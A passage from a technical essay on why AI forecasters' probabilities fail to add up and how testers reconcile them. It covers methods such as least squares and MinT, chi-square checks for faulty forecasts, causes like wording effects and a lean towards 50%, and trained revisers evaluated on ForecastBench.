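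The regression needs a lot of data because the error of a 35% forecast has a standard deviation of 0.48, nearly five times a typical gap of 0.10. A tester needs about 4,000 resolved sets of questions to distinguish, at two standard errors, whether the whole should absorb a quarter of the gap, as in least squares, or a tenth, as in the MinT example. Economists with short data series have a milder version of this problem, and Blagov and Krause (2026) build a substitute for W from a statistical model of the data. No such model exists for a mixture of questions about elections, wars and product launches, but a tester can pool resolved questions of similar kinds.

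*The optimal reconciliation approach* recommends structural scaling when no past errors are available, as with forecasts based on human judgment. Structural scaling assumes that the finest forecasts have equal, uncorrelated errors and that a total's error variance is proportional to the number of finest parts in it. In the election, the whole then has three times the variance of each part, and reconciliation closes half the gap by adjusting the whole. This assumption is natural for sales, where totals are much larger than their parts and usually have larger errors, but less natural for an AI that forecasts the whole without adding up the parts.

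| Method | First party | Second party | Third party | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 20% | 15% | 10% | 35% |
| Bottom-up | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| Top-down, historical shares | 15% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| Least squares | 17.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| MinT, parts with three times the variance | 17% | 12% | 7% | 36% |
| MinT, structural scaling | 18.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 40% |
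| Equal shifts in log-odds | 17.4% | 13.0% | 8.6% | 39.0% |

The methods that use all four forecasts put the whole between 36% and 40%. Least squares or equal shifts in log-odds is a reasonable default for a tester without thousands of resolved questions, because each guarantees an improvement on its own score and needs no estimate of W.

### Finding the faulty forecast

Reconciliation spreads the correction over all the forecasts, but a tester may want to know which one was wrong. Engineers have the same problem with flow meters in a chemical plant. What flows into a junction must flow out, so readings that don't balance show that at least one meter is faulty. Engineers call a large fault a gross error and look for it with a chi-square test.

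The test puts the gaps in all the equations into a vector, r, and computes r′V⁻¹r, where V is the covariance matrix the gaps would have if there were only ordinary errors. If those errors are normally distributed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent equations.

For the election, suppose that ordinary errors are independent and have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The gap then has a variance of 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, and the statistic is 0.10²/0.0016 = 6.25. With one equation, ordinary errors push the statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so something is probably wrong. But the test can't identify which forecast is at fault, because setting aside any one of the four leaves no equation to violate, which makes all four equally suspect.

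A second partition of the same event can break the tie. Suppose the tester also asks for the probability that the next prime minister will come from one of the three parties and be under 50 on taking office, and for the probability that they will come from one of the three parties and be 50 or over. The AI answers 17% and 28%. These also sum to 45%, so there are now two gaps of ten points, and the whole appears in both equations. The tester sets aside one forecast at a time and tests what remains:

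| Forecast set aside | Comparison that remains | Statistic | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parties with whole, ages with whole | 11.4 | 5.99 |
| The whole | Parties with ages | 0 | 3.84 |
| Any one party | Ages with whole | 8.3 | 3.84 |
| Either age group | Parties with whole | 6.25 | 3.84 |

Only setting aside the overall forecast of 35% removes the conflict, so that forecast is probably wrong. If it were right, the AI would have had to make at least two separate errors of matching size. If one party's forecast had been wrong instead, the age forecasts would have agreed with the overall forecast and the party forecasts would not. The test still would not have shown which party's forecast was wrong, because all three appear only in the same equation. To separate them, the tester would have to ask for a forecast for each combination of party and age group.

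Extra questions also improve the reconciled forecasts. With the two age groups included, least squares raises the whole to 39.5% instead of 37.5%, because two partitions now imply a higher number. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)*. They construct new series as combinations of the original ones, forecast those too, and project, which can reduce the error variance of the original forecasts.

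### When a few forecasts are very wrong

In the example with age groups, least squares lowers all five other forecasts, although the evidence suggests that only the forecast for the whole was wrong. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so the method spreads a single bad forecast's error over the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, reduce this effect by minimising other functions of the changes, such as the sum of their absolute values. Another option is the Huber loss, which treats small changes like least squares and large ones like absolute values.

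Minimising the total absolute change in the example moves the whole from 35% to 45% and leaves the other forecasts alone, for a total change of ten points. Any other repair requires a larger total change, because it has to alter both the party and the age-group forecasts. With only one partition, this method doesn't identify a single best repair, because every way of dividing the ten points among the four forecasts gives the same total change.

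In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that the method using absolute values with equal weights performed well on medium- and long-range forecasts, and was sometimes the best they tried. This is encouraging for one-off questions, because the method needs no covariance matrix.

Both the chi-square search and the robust methods assume that most of the forecasts are sound, but a lean towards 50% affects all of them. In the earlier example of a lean, the AI answered 26%, 22% and 18% for the parties and 46% for the whole, when the correct figure for the whole was 45%. With the same lean, it would give 23.6% and 32.4% for the two age groups. The parties sum to 66% and the age groups to 56%, so the whole again looks too low, and minimising absolute changes would raise it to 56%. If only the forecast for the whole were wrong, the gap between it and the sum of the parts would be the same in every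 partition. Here the gap is 20 points with three parts and 10 points with two, because a lean towards 50% produces a gap proportional to the number of parts minus one. A tester should therefore compare partitions with different numbers of parts before attributing the mismatch to the forecast for the whole.

### Bounds, counts and full distributions

Projection onto the equation alone can produce impossible probabilities. If the AI had answered 30%, 14% and 1% for the parties and 35% for the whole, the gap would again be ten points, and taking 2.5 points from each party would leave the third at −1.5%. The tester can also require that no probability be negative, which gives 27%, 11%, 0% and 38%. This keeps the guarantee on squared error, but it gives the third party no chance. Equal shifts in log-odds avoid this because the resulting probabilities can never reach 0 or 1. They give 26.4%, 12.0%,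 0.8% and 39.2%.

The reconciled election forecasts already form a complete probability distribution, since whatever the three parties don't receive belongs to the others. An AI that forecasts disease cases in each district has to give a distribution for every district and for the country, and making the averages add up doesn't make those distributions consistent. The spread of the national total also depends on whether the districts tend to have bad years at the same time.

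Girolimetto and colleagues reconcile forecast distributions by simulation. They draw a possible value for every series at every level, project that set of values so that it adds up, and repeat. Together, the projected sets form a coherent distribution. On data for Australian GDP and tourism, the best versions of this method scored significantly better than the unreconciled distributions. To draw the values jointly, they use past errors to estimate how errors at different levels vary together.

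Projected counts can be negative or fractional. Comiskey instead builds the distribution of the total from those of the parts, assuming that the parts are independent, and then reweights it so that its average matches the direct forecast for the total. Suppose the forecasts for two districts average two and three cases, and both follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. The total is then Poisson with an average of five. If the direct forecast is six, the reweighting multiplies the probability of n cases by a factor proportional to 1.2ⁿ. This gives a Poisson distribution with an average of six, in which every possible value is still a whole number. But the district averages still sum to five, so the averages add up only if the tester has reconciled them beforehand.

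Other methods for counts use a form of Bayes's rule. They multiply the probability that the parts imply for each outcome by the probability from the direct forecast, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. In the election, the parts imply 45% for the three parties and the direct forecast is 35%, so the result is (0.45 × 0.35)/(0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.65), or 30.6%. This is lower than both forecasts because the method treats them as independent pieces of evidence that each favour another party, but two answers from the same AI are not independent.

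### Moving error between levels

Reconciliation can improve some sales forecasts much more than others. In *The Nixtlaverse*, Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) reconciled forecasts for 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to the company total. They work at Nixtla, which makes the software they used. They measured each series' average error relative to a simple benchmark, so lower is better.

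One set of base forecasts came from LightGBM, a machine-learning method, and had a badly biased total. Bottom-up reconciliation lowered the error of the total from 2.163 to 1.723 but raised the error for departments from 1.149 to 5.694. Someone who looked only at the company total would have counted this as a success. MinT with weights estimated from past errors reduced the error of the total to 0.605 and improved accuracy at every reported level. The other main set of forecasts came from AutoETS, a statistical method with almost no bias in its total, and reconciliation hardly changed their accuracy. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that reconciliation "redistributes error rather than consistently reducing it".

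This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one combined score for all the forecasts in the set. The guarantee applies to the least-squares projection scored by a sum of squared errors, not to bottom-up reconciliation or an average of relative errors. Even where it holds, forecasts at one level can get much worse if the gains elsewhere are larger.

The gains can also come mostly at one level, without making forecasts at the others worse. In an example that forecasts Australia's prison population, *The optimal reconciliation approach* reports that a version of MinT had an average error of 2.0% for the national total, compared with 4.6% for bottom-up. At the finest level, the errors were closer, at 14.8% for MinT and 15.9% for bottom-up.

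A user who uses forecasts at only one level should compare the errors at that level before and after reconciliation. For an AI's election forecasts, this means scoring questions about single parties separately from questions about groups of parties, over enough past elections to distinguish a real difference from chance.

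## Why an AI's forecasts fail to add up

Reconciliation removes a gap between forecasts without explaining it, but the right correction depends on the cause. For example, if the AI's forecasts lean towards 50%, a tester has to undo that lean before reconciling them. A new national forecast is needed if the AI has more information about the regions than about the country. Testers can often tell such causes apart because they leave different patterns in the answers. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt and deliberate misreporting can also cause gaps, but the causes below can produce them without either.

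### The wording of the event

People judge an event's probability differently depending on whether the question names the event's parts. In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a death in the United States is due to a given natural cause. Their estimates were 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack, and 33% for all other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Other participants, who judged natural causes as a single category, answered 58%.

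The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is:

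P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. Naming the parts of an event brings to mind evidence that a general description does not, so the named parts together have at least as much support as the whole.

Suppose only three parties can win an election, and each has a support of 2 when named. Someone who judges the first party's chances compares it with "some other party", a vague description that has a support of only 3, although the other two parties would have 4 between them if named. The first party therefore gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Each of the other parties also gets 40% when judged this way, so the total is 120%. "Some other party" gets 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, so the probabilities that the first party wins and that it loses still sum to 100%. If the question names the second and third parties instead, their combined support rises to 4 and their probability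 to 4/(4 + 2), or 67%.

Some AI systems show part of this pattern. In *Beyond Calibration*, the audit that Kato cites, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 of the texts, the label records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 concern the findings of medical studies. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies.

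Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, answered the same questions with its reasoning switched off. Its answers were measured in two ways, by the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its reply and by a probability it wrote out. Since exactly one label applies to each text, coherent answers must average 33.3% for single labels and 66.7% for the other questions, whatever the texts contain.

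| Average answer | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Is the label not X? | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% | (not asked) |
| Sum over the three labels | 100% | 114% | 71% | 103% |

Jev's single-label answers sum to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 texts, while its yes/no pairs sum to much closer to 100%. Human judgments show the same pattern, which support theory explains. But the theory also predicts that naming the two alternatives should raise their probability, and for Jev it lowered it from 67.4% to 62.4%. Naming them also lowered Qwen's first-word answers, which sum to only 71%, the opposite of the human pattern. Support theory therefore correctly predicts that Jev's single-label answers sum to more than 100%, but the mechanism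 it proposes does not fit the results.

Qwen's two sets of answers show that a gap can come from how the tester reads the model's answers. Judged by the first word of its answers, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in only four. When it wrote out its probabilities, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in ten. Both results are weak evidence about forecasting the future, since the answers concerned texts in the prompt. Li and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 6.0 points on average, about as much as the totals of its yes/no pairs differed from 100%, so some of the incoherence may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

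Merging two answers into one can have a much larger effect. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied d3, a family of models that assign a probability to each option in multiple-choice questions about images. For one image, the smallest model gave a 98% probability that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were combined into one option, "upper left or bottom right", the model gave it a probability of only 31%.

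Across 3,427 merged options, that model gave each one an average of 11.5 points less than the total it gave the option's members. In 31% of cases, the merged option received at least five points less than one of its own members. The shortfall was about the same whether the model had answered the original question correctly (11.0 points) or wrongly (12.2 points), so a lack of knowledge about the image doesn't explain it. The largest model in the family had a shortfall of 5.4 points.

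Noh and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of the original options predicted the merged option's probability better than adding them did. The geometric mean worked best for the smallest model. For example, if three options have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and the first two are merged, the geometric mean of 60 and 10 is 24.5. Rescaled with the remaining option's 30 so that the two total 100%, this gives the merged option 24.5/54.5, or 45%, when it should get 70%. The model behaves as though it scores how well each option's text fits the image, so a text that is half wrong gets a low score.

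Before concluding that merging the options changed a forecast, a tester should also reorder the options without merging any. In the Qwen3-VL models that Noh and colleagues tested, reordering alone moved about 23 to 25 points of probability between the options, roughly as much as regrouping did.

### Sampling and the pull towards a prior

The earlier examples assumed that the AI moves every probability part of the way to 50%. The Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that psychologists proposed in 2020, gives one reason a forecaster might do this. In this model, the forecaster has coherent probabilities but can't access them directly. To answer a question, the forecaster imagines N cases and counts the number, x, in which the event happens. A small sample can mislead, so the forecaster combines the count with a prior, meaning an expectation about probabilities in general.

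With a symmetric prior of strength β, this is equivalent to adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. The answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β). For an event with underlying probability p, the average answer is:

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This is a lean towards 50% with λ = 2β/(N + 2β). With ten imagined cases and β = 1, an event with a probability of 10% gets an average forecast of 16.7%. The prior adds a fixed β/(N + 2β) to each answer, here 8.3 points. The sum of three parts includes this amount three times and the whole includes it once, so the average gap is twice the amount, or 16.7 points. The coherent forecaster in Paleka and colleagues' noise test also answers by sampling, but it reports the raw share of cases without a prior, so its gaps average out to zero.

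Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this account to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long superseded. They asked each model for the probability of each event in 24 pairs, half about English weather and half about politics, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then combined the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. One of these, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), adds two answers and subtracts two, so the surpluses cancel. Another, P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), adds two answers and subtracts only one, so one surplus remains.

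As in people, the models' average for an expression was further from zero the more its added terms outnumbered its subtracted ones. Larger models deviated less. Repeated answers to the same question varied most when they were near 50%, as they would if the models were counting imagined cases.

This evidence also fits explanations other than the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who gave the same answer to every question would produce similar deviations. So would a forecaster who sometimes misreads its imagined cases. If it misreads each one with probability d, it reports (1 − 2d)p + d on average, which again leans towards 50%. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data can't distinguish misreading from a prior. They favour the prior because next-word prediction mathematically resembles Bayesian inference, though the resemblance depends on an assumption that may not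 hold for individual words in a text.

A lean toward 50% can be tested for without knowing its cause, and Jev's averages in the table partly fit one. A lean of λ raises an average of one third by λ/6 and lowers an average of two thirds by the same amount. Jev's single-label answers were 4.7 points too high and its "either Y or Z" answers 4.3 points too low, and both errors imply a λ of about 0.27. Its "not X" answers, however, were almost correct on average. A uniform lean of that size would also keep every answer between about 14% and 86%, but Jev gave some single-label answers below 10% or above 90%. In those cases, its yes/no pairs missed 100% by only 1.8 points on average, compared with 14.2 points when the single-label answer was between 30% and 70%. If Jev does lean toward 50%, it does so mainly in its less confident answers.

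In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills compared GPT-5 with people on yes/no pairs and other tests. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed the yes/no test almost perfectly. It may still have a lean, because yes/no pairs can't reveal one.

Repeating each question helps identify the source of a lean. With ten imagined cases and β = 1, answers about an event with a probability of 50% would have a standard deviation of 13 points. Raising these to 1,000 cases and β = 100 would leave the lean unchanged but reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points. If a model leans but gives the same answer every time, as GPT-OSS-120B usually did in the stock experiment, sampling a few cases can't be the reason, but training that rewards caution might be.

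Language models may also produce some numbers too often because those numbers are common in text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. A forecaster with the same bias would turn 29% into 30% and 11% into 10%. These errors go in both directions, so they would cause small, irregular gaps instead of a steady excess.

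### Knowledge that stays at one level

An AI may know a lot about the parts of a population and still give a poor estimate for the whole. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) used the law of total probability to look for such failures. They repeatedly split a population in two to build a tree of increasingly narrow groups. At every level, they described each group to a language model, asked for an estimate, and averaged the answers, weighted by group size.

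To estimate what share of a country's adults support a policy, for example, a tester could split the adults by sex, then age, then education, then where they live. Four two-way splits produce 16 groups. The average of the model's figures for these groups, weighted by group size, should equal its direct answer for the country. The same is true of its figures for the two, four and eight larger groups from the earlier splits.

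Wolf and colleagues found widespread inconsistency between leading models' estimates for wholes and for their parts, across several subject areas. They then examined persona prompting, in which the prompt describes the people whose views the model is to estimate. Totals rebuilt from estimates for narrow groups were often closer to data from real people than the models' direct estimates for the whole, a pattern they call the "macro fallacy". It persisted when they changed the estimation task or the tree that divides the whole into groups. A different prompting method, which they call implicit prompting, achieved part of the same gain in accuracy. They conclude that the models have relevant knowledge about the groups but don't reliably use it when they estimate the whole.

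Totals rebuilt from group forecasts may be more accurate partly because averaging cancels some of the errors. If the forecasts for 16 equally large groups each have an independent error of 8 points, their average has an error of 2 points, even if the model is no more accurate about each group than about the country. A tester can check for this by asking the national question 16 times, ideally in different wordings, and averaging the answers. If the rebuilt total is still closer to the truth than that average, the detailed questions drew out knowledge that the broad question did not.

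A lean towards 50% can't explain a gap between an AI's overall forecast and the weighted average of its group forecasts if the group sizes come from reliable data. If the lean moves every forecast a fifth of the way to 50%, the weighted average also moves a fifth of the way, so it still matches the overall forecast. By contrast, the lean accumulates when the probabilities of an event's separate parts are added up. If the AI estimates the group sizes instead and leans towards 50% there too, it will give small groups too much weight, which can produce a gap.

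More detail doesn't always help, and Potash's rebuilt answers were no better overall than the direct ones. But his prompts contained all the evidence needed for every question, so there was no missing detail to recover for the broad questions. Wolf and colleagues instead asked about real populations, so the model had to draw on what it learned in training, much of which concerns particular kinds of people.

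A language model may also know more about a total than about its parts. For example, it may have read several published forecasts of a country's total electric car sales, but nothing about sales in most of the country's districts. Its national forecast will then probably be better than the sum of its district forecasts. The tester can't tell from the gap alone whether the model has better information about the total or the parts, and needs outcomes or other reliable data to find out.

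### Division of labour

A system made of several models can give incoherent forecasts even if each model is coherent. Suppose one model gives three regional parties 20%, 15% and 10%, and the three together 45%. A second model gives them 10%, 10% and 5%, and 25% together. If the system takes the individual forecasts from the first model and the combined forecast from the second, its individual forecasts sum to 45% but its combined forecast is 25%.

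Kotawala proves when this can happen in systems that take each answer from one designated component. Local coherence guarantees overall coherence if and only if every combination of locally coherent answers is also jointly coherent. This condition holds when one component handles every question about the election and another handles every question about drought, provided that no logical constraint connects the two subjects. It fails when a constraint links questions that belong to different components, such as when the parts of a partition are divided among them, or when two components answer the same question and the system doesn't make them agree. The theorem shows that incoherent combinations are possible in these cases, but it doesn't show that they are common.

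Averaging the models' forecasts avoids the problem. If both models answer every election question, the averages for the parties are 15%, 12.5% and 7.5%, which add up to the 35% average for the three together. An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent. But every model then has to answer every question, and dividing the questions between models is meant to avoid that extra work.

Kotawala measured how often this failure occurs in practice with four fairly small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. He first adjusted each model's answers to be coherent across each group of related questions. He then built combined forecasts by taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model, so any incoherence had to come from the mixing. The 1,876 combined forecasts were incoherent 94% of the time for partitions, 66% for yes/no pairs, 43% for questions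 about "A or B" and 33% for questions about "A and B".

These shares count any departure from coherence, however small. Half of the 1,770 combined forecasts that Kotawala could later compare with outcomes were within a straight-line distance of 0.004 of a coherent set, which for a yes/no pair is a gap of about half a percentage point. Partitions had larger errors, with a mean distance of 0.118. In a four-part partition, that distance means the total is off by about 24 percentage points.

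The size of the errors follows from how much the models disagree. For a partition, the average squared distance should equal the variance between the models' answers to a question, averaged over the questions. If the standard deviation of those answers is typically ten points, the typical distance is 0.10, and the total for a four-part partition is typically off by 20 points. Kotawala's measurements came within 7% of the predicted average squared distance for every kind of question except "A and B", where they were 17% lower. A tester can make the same comparison, and an average squared distance much larger than predicted must also have another cause.

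Four specialists' forecasts for the sector of the largest AI stock-market debut summed to 250%. A lean toward 50% can't account for this total, because four answers of exactly 50% would sum to only 200%. Each specialist saw a question about a single sector, with no sign that the other questions existed. The total was probably so high because each found plenty of support for the sector it was asked about and little for the unnamed alternatives.

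Kotawala used 20 partitions to test the effect of hiding the alternatives. When specialists saw only their own question, the mean distance was 0.519. When they also saw all the alternatives, one another's earlier answers, and the rule that the total must be 100%, it fell to 0.298. The errors shrank on 16 partitions and grew on three, but a good deal of incoherence remained. Because the specialists received all this information at once, the experiment can't show which part helped.

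Even a single model's forecasts can fail to add up if it answers related questions in separate sessions. When Kotawala mixed answers from four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, again after making each run coherent, the mean distance from coherence for partitions was 0.058, about half the figure for four different models. Using a panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the mean distance for partitions from 0.118 to 0.072, but about a quarter of the combined forecasts were still more than 0.10 from coherence.

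### Limits of computation

Even a single, well-informed forecaster may be unable to work out everything its forecasts imply. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that checking the probabilities of a list of logical statements for coherence is NP-complete.

Checking whether probabilities are coherent is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in computer science. If every statement has a probability of 100%, the probabilities are coherent only if some outcome makes all the statements true at once, and the satisfiability problem is to find out whether such an outcome exists. Checking coherence remains hard even if each statement links only two events, as in "the bridge opens or the ferry keeps running", although without probabilities it is easy to check whether a set of two-event statements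 can all be true at once.

A fast forecaster can still be coherent. The imaginary forecaster in Paleka and colleagues' noise test would be both if it reused one set of 400 simulated outcomes for every question. But every outcome in the set has to be possible, and if many rules constrain the events, finding outcomes that satisfy all of them is the satisfiability problem again. A language model also can't carry such a set from one fresh session to the next.

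Full coherence is even harder for questions about mathematics. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about a digit of π that nobody has computed, one for each possible value. Giving each value 10% is sensible, and the answers sum to 100%. But the laws of arithmetic already determine the digit, so a fully coherent forecaster would have to give 100% to the correct value. This would require knowing every logical consequence of what it already knows, which no finite reasoner can do.

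*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them every day. Traders bet on the statements, using the probabilities as prices, and each follows a strategy that a computer can carry out quickly. A program meets the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use.

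They also proved that such a program learns to make its forecasts add up. If a fast procedure generates an endless series of partitions, the sum of the program's probabilities for the parts approaches 100%, even before the program can work out which part is true. The result puts no limit on how long this takes. On any given day, some of the program's forecasts may be incoherent, and a bettor who spotted them could make a sure profit. The standard rules out a simple pattern of errors that a trader could exploit forever.

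Computational limits can excuse only some gaps. Nobody can expect an AI to find every contradiction among a thousand interlocking questions, but checking the election forecasts takes only one addition, as does checking each partition on which the AIs in this section failed.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once, as they probably did in the forecasts that summed to 250%. A tester should therefore change one thing at a time and see how much of the gap remains.

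| Cause | Typical pattern | Discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the event | Two descriptions of the same event get different probabilities, and an "A or B" option may even get less than A alone | Keep the event fixed and change its description, for example from "not X" to "either Y or Z" |
| Method of reading the answer | The same model's answers sum to too little by one method and too much by another | Compare first-word probabilities with written ones |
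| Lean towards 50% | Yes/no pairs add up, but the gap grows in proportion to the number of parts minus one | Divide the same event into different numbers of parts, then average over groups of known size, which should leave no gap |
| Knowledge held at one level | Forecasts at one level are consistently closer to the truth, and averages over groups of known size disagree with the direct answer | Compare both levels with outcomes or survey data, and compare the rebuilt total with an average of equally many direct answers |
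| Division of labour | Each component's answers add up, and the combined gap is about as large as the components' disagreement predicts | Have one component answer every question in one session |
| Limits of computation | Simple partitions add up, but large sets of interlocking questions don't, even in a single prompt | Show all the questions together, then vary the number of links between them and the reasoning effort |

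## Correcting forecasts and training models to be coherent

Once testers know why a set of forecasts doesn't add up, they can sometimes remove the cause, for example by giving every question to the same model. If they can't, someone has to change either the forecasts or the model that makes them. Either change can shrink the gap without improving accuracy, so a small gap is then weaker evidence of the forecaster's quality.

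Correcting for a known cause of incoherence can make forecasts worse if the correction is the wrong size. Yuan and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5.1's lean towards 50% by multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by 1.73, a figure from earlier work on a different system. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, and the squared error of yes/no pairs rose by 61%. When two answers already conflict, pushing both away from 50% can increase the conflict. A tester should therefore estimate the size of a system's lean from that system's own past forecasts.

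### Revising forecasts with the reasoning behind them

Projection uses only the numbers, but an AI forecaster also gives reasons, which may show which of two conflicting forecasts is based on better evidence. For example, an AI might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. It may have based the first number on how united the candidate's party is, and the second on polls and the economy. A reader who sees both explanations can combine the evidence.

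Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this. They started with the clusters of related questions they had built around ForecastBench questions. The clusters averaged about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, using web pages published before the question's release date. It gave a probability, a short explanation, and lists of reasons for and against. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in a cluster and gave a revised probability for each question.

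They trained the smaller model to minimise three penalties with roughly equal weights:

- The first was the Brier score on the original questions. The related questions didn't count here, because their outcomes were mostly unknown.
- The second was for incoherence: the squared amount by which each yes/no pair or partition missed 100%, plus any fall in probability along a chain of nested events where it should have stayed level or risen.
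- The third was the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discouraged large changes.

The test used 1,587 new questions, released between May and July 2026. The revised forecasts were better on every measure:

| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-5.1's forecasts | Revised forecasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Squared error of yes/no pairs | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
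| Squared error of partitions | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Average violation in nested chains | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The revised forecasts still didn't add up exactly. The typical partition missed 100% by 15 percentage points, down from 47.

Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. The last column below combines yes/no pairs and partitions.

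| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Repeated forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reviser, without further training | −5.8% | −18% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
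| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the constraints, without seeing the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Accuracy and coherence depended on different parts of the method. Without the reasoning, the model lost most of its gain in accuracy but hardly any of its gain in coherence. Without the penalty for incoherence, it was just as accurate but much less coherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs all the parts to improve both accuracy and coherence, and the table supports that. It also suggests that the gain in accuracy came mainly from training on outcomes with the reasoning included, and that making the forecasts add up contributed little.

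The two GPT-5.1 rows show the same split within one model. Its forecasts became more accurate but only slightly more coherent when it read the reasoning and revised one question at a time. When it had to satisfy the constraints and saw only the questions and the first forecasts, its forecasts became perfectly coherent but less accurate.

The full method's advantage over averaging ten runs is also uncertain. Its Brier score was better, but not by a statistically significant amount. A tester who can't train a model can therefore get much of the improvement in accuracy by asking each question ten times and averaging the answers, although the probabilities in many partitions will still add up to a total far from 100%.

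### Why projection helped so little

Projection can't raise the total squared error of a set of forecasts if the constraints are valid, but it improved the benchmark score by only 2.8%. No improvement was guaranteed, because the benchmark scores only the original question in each cluster.

In the candidate example, projection changes both forecasts to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens, but the score gets worse on a benchmark that includes only the first question.

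Yuan and colleagues' results for yes/no pairs show the same effect on real questions. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score on "Will it happen?" and "Will it not happen?", because the errors are the same size. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. If projection had used only the pairs, both scores would have become the average of the two minus a quarter of the mean squared gap:

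(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524

The average score over all the questions would have improved from 0.164 to 0.152, but the score on the original questions would have been very slightly worse. All the improvement would have been on the negated questions, which don't count toward the benchmark, so the 2.8% gain must have come from the nested chains and partitions.

Language models write the related questions, and forecasts for these may be less reliable than forecasts for the original questions. A user who cares only about the original question should give its forecast more weight in the projection, or use past questions to test whether projection improves that forecast.

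### An earlier attempt

Paleka and colleagues had already tried in 2024 to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now obsolete. For each question, it generated related questions, asked the model all of them, and corrected the answers as the logarithmic-market trader would. It then returned only the corrected forecast for the original question.

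The system's own answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. For the first question, the system combines the first two answers and returns about 55%, but for the second it combines the last two and returns about 65%. Repeating the correction can reduce such differences, but the cost rises steeply. With all ten checks, Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost per question of about two cents for one round and $2,500 for four. They therefore tried only three of the checks, for up to four rounds. The table shows the results after four rounds on questions drawn from news articles, with violations measured by the logarithmic-market measure.

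| Check used for the correction | Violation of that check | Average violation over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Yes/no pairs | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both of these | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

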